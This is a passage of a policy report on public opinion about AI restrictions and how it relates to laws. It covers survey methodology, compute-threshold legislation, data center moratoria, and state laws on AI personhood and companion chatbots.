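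### After people have discussed it

A deliberative poll gives people more time to consider a subject than an ordinary survey does. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, have them discuss the subject with balanced information available, and then survey them again. Because the same people answer twice, this is one of the few designs that can show individuals changing their minds.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people from several countries changed their views substantially on some questions after discussing how AI chatbots should behave. At the start, people who had never used a chatbot were much less tolerant of offensive chatbots than users were. The two groups mostly moved towards each other, so some of the difference between them came from views that neither held very firmly.

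Participants in another deliberative poll considered governments' use of AI in placing refugees, running a welfare-to-work program and deciding on parole. Stanford CDDRL, the university's center for research on democracy and development, reports that they became more supportive of using AI overall once they knew more about the cases. This is mild evidence that informed citizens don't always become more cautious, since AI's use in parole decisions might be expected to alarm people.

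The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's most relevant event so far is probably *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from October 2025. It brought together 202 people from across the country to discuss the proposals in a Colorado law on AI, and compared them with a control group of 273. Opinions also change with the news, so only a change beyond the control group's can be due to the discussion. With groups of this size, a simple comparison of their final answers has a margin of error of about nine points, so it would detect only large effects.

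The Colorado law regulates algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Learning how such an algorithm works may well change someone's view of it. The effect of a weekend of discussion on opinions about sentient AI is harder to predict, because the experts would disagree about whether sentient AI can exist. Participants might become more cautious because nobody can rule out suffering, or they might decide that a law against something so poorly defined is unworkable.

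### The slaughterhouse surveys

The closest warning is the Sentience Institute's own 2017 survey of 1,094 US adults about food, in which 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, 49% a ban on factory farming and 33% a ban on all animal farming. As in AIMS, these percentages leave out people without an opinion. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, by Neil Dullaghan, puts support for the slaughterhouse ban at 43% of everyone asked. That is surprisingly high for a country where about 1% of people are vegetarian, according to one estimate Dullaghan cites.

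Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray of Oklahoma State University repeated the question about banning slaughterhouses in 2018, expecting a different answer, and again found 47% support. They then asked supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that without them they could not eat meat. About 27% said they had not. Excluding those people reduced support to 34%. The true rate of misunderstanding was probably higher, since it is embarrassing to admit to a researcher that you supported a ban without understanding it.

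In Sentience Institute surveys, support for closing all slaughterhouses was 47% in 2017, 45% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, so the national total was stable. But in the 2017 survey, 97% also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them otherwise. At least 44% must therefore have wanted to close every slaughterhouse while leaving everyone free to eat meat.

Dullaghan tested support for banning slaughterhouses differently in 2022. Respondents on Prolific read a definition of "slaughterhouse" and a statement that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal. They also read an argument for the ban (killing animals is wrong) and one against it (people have a right to eat meat, and existing practices are humane and keep meat affordable). They could support the ban, oppose it or say they did not know, and some also had to explain their answer.

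| Survey | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, no explanation required | 350 | 20.4% | 62.7% | 16.9% |
| July, explanation required | 350 | 7.9% | 75.3% | 16.9% |
| August–September, explanation required | 2,698 | 15.7% | 67.7% | 16.6% |

The 7.9% figure is the most striking result but the least reliable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3% to 14%, and before weighting the two July groups differed by only five points, a gap that chance alone could nearly produce. The larger survey is more reliable, with an interval from 13% to 18.8%. Even among people who did not have to explain themselves, support for the ban was only half what it was in the earlier surveys, so most of the fall must have another cause.

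So much changed at once that it is impossible to tell which change caused the difference. The definition may have corrected misunderstandings, and the opposing argument may have reminded people that they like eating meat. Mentioning Congress made the ban seem like a real prospect, and a plain choice between support and opposition leaves less room for agreeing out of habit. Dullaghan also suggests that people who agreed in the original surveys were partly signalling that factory farming is bad. If so, the earlier figures partly measured disapproval of factory farming rather than support for a law.

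### What happened when people voted

In September 2022, 37% of Swiss voters backed an initiative to abolish factory farming. In November 2024, nearly two-thirds of Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses within the city. Support in both of these later votes was well below the 45% to 49% in the Sentience Institute's surveys, but well above Dullaghan's figure, which is about 19% if we exclude people who did not know.

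The two proposals differed, though neither would have stopped people from eating meat. Denver residents could have voted for the ban and still bought lamb from elsewhere, so a national ban would presumably have won less support.

A vote in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in November 2022 came closer, with 48% in favor of banning new slaughterhouses inside the city limits. But the campaigners said they objected only to having a slaughterhouse nearby, so the result is more like local opposition to a data center than support for animal rights.

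### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The AIMS ban questions share most of the features that made the slaughterhouse figure misleading. The Sentience Institute wrote both sets of questions in the same "I support a ban" format, gave no arguments on either side and left out people with no opinion when reporting the results. Neither survey reversed the wording of its ban statements. The institute says it avoided reversing many statements in the food survey to minimize confusion, but was unsure whether this was right.

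The comparison with a slaughterhouse ban is weaker when we consider what supporters would give up. A slaughterhouse ban would take away meat, which almost all its supporters eat several times a week, and that conflict is much of the reason to doubt their answers. Supporters of a sentient AI ban face no such conflict, because people do not own sentient machines, or at least do not agree that they do. The ban would leave daily life as it is, so people who prefer the status quo can comfortably support it.

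Even for meat, what people buy is an imperfect guide to how they vote. Dullaghan cites research on cage-free eggs that found many people vote to ban a product they buy. Someone might buy the cheaper eggs because one shopper can't change an industry, and still want a law that applies to everyone.

People who oppose sentient AI have never had to give up anything for that opinion, but that could change if a ban began to threaten products people use. In the late 2024 AIMS survey, 17% of respondents believed that sentient AI already exists and another 38% were not sure. If a regulator came to believe that a popular chatbot was sentient, its maker would surely tell customers that the ban would take away their assistant. Supporters of the ban would then have to accept losing a product they use, much as meat eaters would have to accept losing meat if slaughterhouses closed.

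Rethink Priorities has in effect run a similar test on closing slaughterhouses and on pausing AI. Both surveys used Prolific and presented both sides. Support for closing slaughterhouses was 16%, compared with about 43% in the earlier surveys. Support for the AI pause was 51%, compared with about 60%, and was still twice the opposition. So support for a popular restriction does not always fall as sharply as it did for closing slaughterhouses when a pollster presents both sides.

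A ban on sentient AI, like the pause, would take nothing away from most people today. But it would also be permanent and concern something few respondents have thought about in detail, as with the slaughterhouse ban, so support would probably fall further than it did for the pause. Dreksler and colleagues found 31% support for banning AI with subjective experience, about midway between the two results, among respondents who had not heard the case against a ban.

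## Laws that limit computing power, and the part opinion played

Computing power is easier to regulate than sentience or superintelligence, because it comes from physical chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors cannot test a machine for sentience, and experts disagree about how to recognize superintelligence. The public seems open to regulating computing power, since 64% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported banning data centers large enough to train superintelligence.

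### Why regulators count computing power

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for regulating AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials can detect large data centers, count the chips in them and stop particular buyers from getting more. A handful of companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them.

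Most of the rules concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so regulators can use it to judge roughly which models need attention before anyone has tested them.

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

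Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

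6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but well below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. A model of this size therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules for such models but not under California's.

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with a tenth as much compute in a little over two years. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, and a threshold on training compute does not count that extra computation.

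The problem is more basic for sentient AI, because training compute does not measure sentience. If sentience depends on how a system is built, someone might create it with very little compute. Butlin and Lappas give the Perceiver as an example of accidental progress towards a global workspace, and it used a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP. If only living things can be sentient, no amount of computing will produce sentience. A compute limit would delay sentient AI only if sentience requires the huge training runs that the limit prevents, and even then the delay would be a side effect. The limit would do even less about AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which AIMS respondents were keener to ban.

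### Thresholds in laws and bills

These are the main measures with a compute threshold:

| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting of training plans and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notifying the European Commission, testing, managing risks, reporting serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
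| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Safety plans, audits, a means of shutdown, and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publishing safety plans, reporting critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
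| California SB 27 | 10²⁵ FLOP and $1 billion a year in research spending | A cap on the share of compute used for research | Introduced in December 2026 |

The laws in force require reporting and testing, but none bans training a model above a certain size. These laws probably slow development very little, because writing a safety plan is cheap compared with a training run that costs $100 million or more.

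SB 1047 came closer to a prohibition, since it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act had a similar provision when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The final version follows California's SB 53 and omits that provision.

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of any compute threshold. But a year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so he probably objected more to what SB 1047 required of companies than to how it selected them.

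The European threshold is more flexible. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has followed California in enacting a law on safety plans and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices about implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

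SB 27 is the only measure in the table that would limit compute directly. The largest developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for research on frontier AI, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). For a period after finishing a model, they could sell access to it but not use it to automate their own research. Both rules would start in April 2027. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill will slow AI down, and they advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

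Because the cap is a percentage, a company could still expand its research by buying more chips. Under a 40% cap, for example, a company with 100,000 chips could use 40,000 for research, and if it tripled its total it could use 120,000. It would have to find customers for the rest, though, so the cap would make each additional research chip considerably more expensive.

### Federal bills in 2026

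Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Congress has passed none of the main safety bills. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress opens in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Main provisions |
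|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Audits of leading developers twice a year, and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Developers of the most powerful systems must be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on "advanced" AI until a new agency has written safety rules |
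| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Evaluations by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, and possible limits on the pace of development |

The last three would each let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them. It would let a federal agency require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs" to development. Compute is the easiest input to measure, so this provision could become a compute cap. Hashim and colleagues say the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

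*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that 68% of likely voters supported in the Data for Progress poll, would go further. It defines superintelligence by its abilities instead of its training compute, covering AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the head of the new agency would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could change the threshold as the technology improves.

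A definition based on abilities is closer to what worries people, but harder to apply. A literal reading of "match or exceed" across a broad range of tasks might already cover the strongest models of 2026. Developers also can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then a ban on developing it has already failed. They know in advance roughly how much compute they will use, which is a good reason to keep a compute threshold in any law that applies before training starts.

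### Moratoria and votes on data centers

The strictest limits on computing so far restrict data center construction. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a halt of up to a year on permits for new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes her as citing utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, but not fear of advanced AI. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that she was also promoting AI use within the state government at the time.

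Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data centers when its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill. By July, 14 state legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers.

Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures that went to voters on November 3 and found that voters took the restrictive side on all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centers. Some measures in other states were weaker. Several were only advisory, and one in Wisconsin requires voters' approval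 for any development costing more than $450 million.

These places are not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so many were in places where residents already objected. But opposition is probably common elsewhere too, at least in Ohio, where 71% of people polled in October by Bowling Green State University favored a temporary ban on building data centers.

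Most of the motives reporters describe are local. Trapnell lists electricity and water use, noise, and the land that data centers take up. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. Mahoney also traces the opposition to Black-led campaigns against pollution, particularly around an xAI facility in Memphis.

Some voters may also have wanted to slow AI down. However, sending a data center to the next county protects a town from noise and dry wells but does very little to protect it from superintelligence. Researchers could separate the motives by asking half of a sample about an AI data center and the other half about an aluminum plant that uses as much power and water. If the data center were much less popular, dislike of AI would be a likely reason.

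Limits measured in megawatts are also a poor substitute for a compute threshold. A 25-megawatt data center could power about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that:

18,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that speed, the data center would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 16 days. A data center small enough to be legal in those four Ohio communities could therefore train a model that European law presumes to pose a systemic risk.

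Local bans could still slow AI if so many places adopted them that companies ran out of suitable sites. New York's order alone is unlikely to slow AI, because the state had not attracted the largest data centers.

### Research on whether policy follows opinion

Bullock and colleagues call public opinion a "well-established antecedent to policy-making", and Anthis and colleagues cite research finding that it influences policy. Political scientists have studied the question for decades, and their findings are more mixed.

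The classic study, *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift was large and the issue prominent. Page and Shapiro also looked at which changed first, and concluded that opinion affected policy more than the reverse.

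*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein's review of 30 studies, found that opinion had an effect in about three-quarters of the cases tested, and that the effect was again stronger on prominent issues. But Burstein argued in 2006 that such estimates are too high. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that already have the public's attention, so researchers rarely study the many obscure decisions on which legislators have little reason to care what voters think.

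Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were much more pessimistic about the public's influence on policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups. After accounting for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups, they found that those of average citizens had almost no independent influence.

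Critics point out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually agree, which makes it hard to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent side won only 53% of the time.

Gilens and Page also found that changes favored by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, and those favored by 80% still happened only about 43% of the time. This finding doesn't depend on this dispute, and it matters more for AI. American lawmaking favors the status quo because a bill can fail in either chamber of Congress or be vetoed. National polls find 60% to 80% support for many restrictions on AI, so judging by this record, most of those restrictions would fail even if the polls were exactly right.

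### Did opinion produce the AI laws?

Changes in public concern alone don't explain the timing of the laws. In Pew Research Center's surveys, concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed level. The 2023 executive order followed that jump, but President Donald Trump revoked it while concern was still high. The strongest federal bills appeared in the second half of 2026, when concern was about the same as in 2023.

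Something other than the level of concern must explain that burst of activity. The AI industry may have contributed. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for more government oversight, and that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Voters may also have begun to care more about an opinion they already held, a change that a question about concern might not detect.

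Countries where people worry more about AI don't always have stricter AI laws. South Koreans were much less worried about AI than Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, yet South Korea has a national AI law whose safety duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the United States has no such federal law.

The veto of SB 1047 shows another difficulty, that a politician can often find a poll to support either decision. The AI Policy Institute's jointly written poll found 62% support for the bill, but a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could lead to tens of millions of dollars in fines for small start-ups. It then mentioned that companies might leave California, and gave no argument for the bill.

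The jointly written question was much fairer, so the veto probably went against public opinion. Newsom apparently saw little political danger in that, perhaps because few Californians knew about the bill.

Politicians say they are responding to voters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who called Americans "deeply concerned" when urging an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. In Hashim and colleagues' newsletter *Transformer*, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want. These statements are weak evidence that public opinion changed anyone's mind, because politicians who already favor a bill have good reason to mention its popularity.

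The Republican representative Nathaniel Moran argued in the same newsletter that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards if they want to win in 2028. He had already sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with a Democrat, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), although Trump resists calls for more oversight. Moran gives voters as his reason, which is at least somewhat more believable because he is departing from the president's position.

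A shift in how federal bills treat state laws also suggests growing political pressure. The Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a revolt by labor unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. A Senate draft in September would still have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, none of the three strongest bills would override stronger state laws.

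### AI as a voting issue

Politicians have more reason to follow opinion on issues that decide how people vote, and AI has rarely been one of them. People who want AI to slow down can still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 very few mentioned AI.

Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who had campaigned on restraining data centers swept races for Congress and governor in the November 2026 midterms. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Candidates in several states had blamed earlier defeats on their support for unpopular data center projects, according to Data Center Watch.

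Still, the candidates in these elections disagreed about many other things, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. The local measures are better evidence because each concerned a specific proposal. They show that many voters will restrict data centers when asked directly, and perhaps that politicians will take notice. But they aren't evidence that voters will reward a politician for limiting training compute, which doesn't lower power bills.

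Concern about electricity bills may nevertheless help people who want to limit AI for other reasons. Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, describes electricity bills as an election issue that hurt the AI industry. A coalition of householders worried about their bills and people who fear superintelligence could get laws passed that neither group could alone. The coalition might break up if companies found a way to build data centers that lowered local bills.

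Democrats are about to control Congress, and some of them want to go further. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day one". Wilkins thinks it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the ban.

### Industry spending

The AI industry is also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes strict state regulation and wants a single national framework. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Targeting a candidate this way can discourage other legislators even if the candidate wins.

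The industry is divided, though. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This division makes it harder to apply the findings of Gilens and Page, who treated the influence of interest groups as a balance between those for and against each proposal. If the richest companies in an industry fund both sides, popular support might matter more than usual. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to be far greater than in the midterms.

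### The case against slowing down

The main objection to compute limits is that they would restrict American companies but not Chinese ones. If advanced AI brings military and economic power, a country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead without making the world safer. Trump made a version of this argument at the United Nations in September 2026. According to Roll Call, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins".

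Sanders and Casar's bill would address part of this by directing the government to seek an international ban and to use policies such as export controls on countries that don't join. Because few companies make advanced chips, the United States can restrict China's compute as well as its own.

But export controls work only if officials know where the chips go. Although chips are easier to count than algorithms, people can apparently still lose track of them. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

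Voters seem to care less than the president does about competing with China on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called that competition highly important, while eight in ten said the same of human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did, so a Republican in Congress who opposes a slowdown may be representing their supporters quite well.

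Other objections concern jobs and research. Technology companies argue that blocking data centers costs communities jobs, and Mills's veto in Maine shows that this argument can persuade a Democratic governor. A pause could also delay useful research. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but researchers might want the most advanced systems to pursue them. Some supporters of regulation have doubts too. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risks seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

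Trump opposes a slowdown but not all oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement that models be approved before release would in effect formalize what his administration already does. A White House group has also given the leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies therefore face some federal checks on their most powerful models even without a new law. Trump prefers those checks to a pause and can veto any bill that goes further, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

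## Laws on AI sentience, human-like chatbots and brain implants

No government appears to have banned the development of sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans or robot-human hybrids, although most people with an opinion backed a ban on developing sentient AI in each AIMS survey from 2021 to 2024. Legislators have instead passed laws on whether AI can be a legal person, how chatbots may respond to people who confide in them, and who may put a chip in someone's body or use data from their brain.

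### Denying AI legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Corporations are legal persons, which is why they can own property and why people can sue them. Several US states have considered whether AI should ever join them:

| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, nature and objects | In force since July 2022 |
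| North Dakota | Defines "person" for reading state law | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Stops courts and other public bodies from recognizing AI as a person | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" | In force since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but did not become law |
| Missouri | Would declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood | Passed the Senate in May 2026, then failed in a House committee |
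| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | Three committee hearings in late 2025, with no vote recorded |

The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or city council in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, atmospheric gases, the weather and nonhuman animals.

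Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reviewed the Utah and Idaho hearings on denying AI legal personhood and found that legislators were mostly worried about animals and nature. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained about a river in Brazil and an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. Her main example involving AI was a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", and she had to rewrite it because humans are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object.

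Public opinion doesn't seem to have driven Utah's law. The legislature passed the bill even after a student told the committee about a state poll in which 60% of Utahns supported using legal rights to protect the Great Salt Lake.

On AI, however, the personhood laws are fairly close to what people say they want. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, only 38% of respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues also found little support for civil and political rights, such as voting, for AI with subjective experience. But these results only cover how people think sentient AI should be treated if it exists. They don't show whether people want it built, and the personhood laws leave developers free to build it.

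They also allow laws against cruelty. Animals are not legal persons in Utah, but the state still punishes people who torture them. Utah could give sentient machines the same protection, which most AIMS respondents favor.

Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. A person with an AI implant still meets that definition and keeps every right, but a human mind copied into a computer probably would not count as human, even if it remembered having been a citizen.

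### Declaring that AI cannot feel

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Its definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike thinking, including superintelligence. The bill does not define sentience, so no discovery about how a system works could change that system's status under it.

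Much of the rest of the bill concerns liability. The owner or user of an AI system would be responsible for the harm it causes, and nobody could shift the blame onto the system. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't require the law to decide whether AI is sentient. Dogs are sentient, for example, and their owners are still liable when they bite people.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also reports a more religious motive. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor of Ohio's bill answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear the image of God. His answer resembles the Sentience Institute's conjecture that people want bans to protect human distinctiveness. But his belief led to a declaration that sentient AI does not exist, which makes a ban on creating it seem unnecessary.

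The declaration could even make a ban on sentient AI ineffective. If Ohio passed the bill and later prohibited sentient AI, a company could argue that its system is nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law. Legislators would have to write an exception into the ban or repeal part of the earlier law. A law against cruelty to sentient machines would have the same problem.

Missouri's version had almost the same wording, but the committee text contains a drafting error. In the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, the sentence meant to deny consciousness to AI has "no government entity" as its subject, so read literally, it denies consciousness to government entities instead.

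A Missouri House committee voted unanimously to kill SB 1012 on May 12, 2026, six days after the Senate had passed it. The vote is weak evidence of what legislators think about machine sentience, because the bill by then also contained rules on political advertising and chatbots. The Columbia Missourian reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce complained of drafting errors and that Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, called the bill overly broad. In its testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), the technology industry group NetChoice objected to the liability the bill would create.

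The Regulatory Review proposes that laws like these expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a scientific body's findings trigger a review. An expiry date would force legislators to revisit a law, which they rarely do when nobody is complaining about it. But The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it describes the laws as permanently closing the question, since a legislature can repeal them at any time.

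### Rules for human-like chatbots

China has the most detailed rules on AI that behaves like a person. They took effect on July 15, 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article.

The rules apply to services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt. Providers of the covered services must not:

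- offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18
- design a service to replace real social relationships
- flatter users excessively, or encourage them to become dependent
- manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions

Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from AI and show a notice after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

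The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to shut a service down, which is a much stronger threat to a company with millions of users.

These rules are meant to protect people. Adults in China may still have a virtual girlfriend, and according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the regulator sees benefits in human-like AI for education and elderly care. The rules cover AI companions but not work assistants, regardless of whether either can feel or suffer. They therefore have little in common with a ban on sentient AI, except that both reflect unease about machines that resemble people.

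California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is milder. It applies to "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think they are talking to a human, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content.

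Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation with them. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that he thought the bill was broad enough to amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Chatbots can say so many different things that hardly any company could promise its product would never say something harmful. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* records that the Assembly passed a new bill on children and companion chatbots on August 31, 2026, and sent it back to the Senate.

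In October 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users, including some against the companion service Character.AI, had made the danger to children more concrete than the danger to machines.

Tennessee came closest to forbidding the creation of human-like AI. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* describes a proposal, SB 1493, that would have applied to developers when they trained a system, before anyone used it. The version the governor signed in May 2026 instead called for a study, with a report due to state leaders by January 31, 2027.

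### Implants and data from the brain

In surveys, even more people support banning AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids than support banning sentient AI. The relevant laws regulate only peripheral aspects of combining humans with machines.

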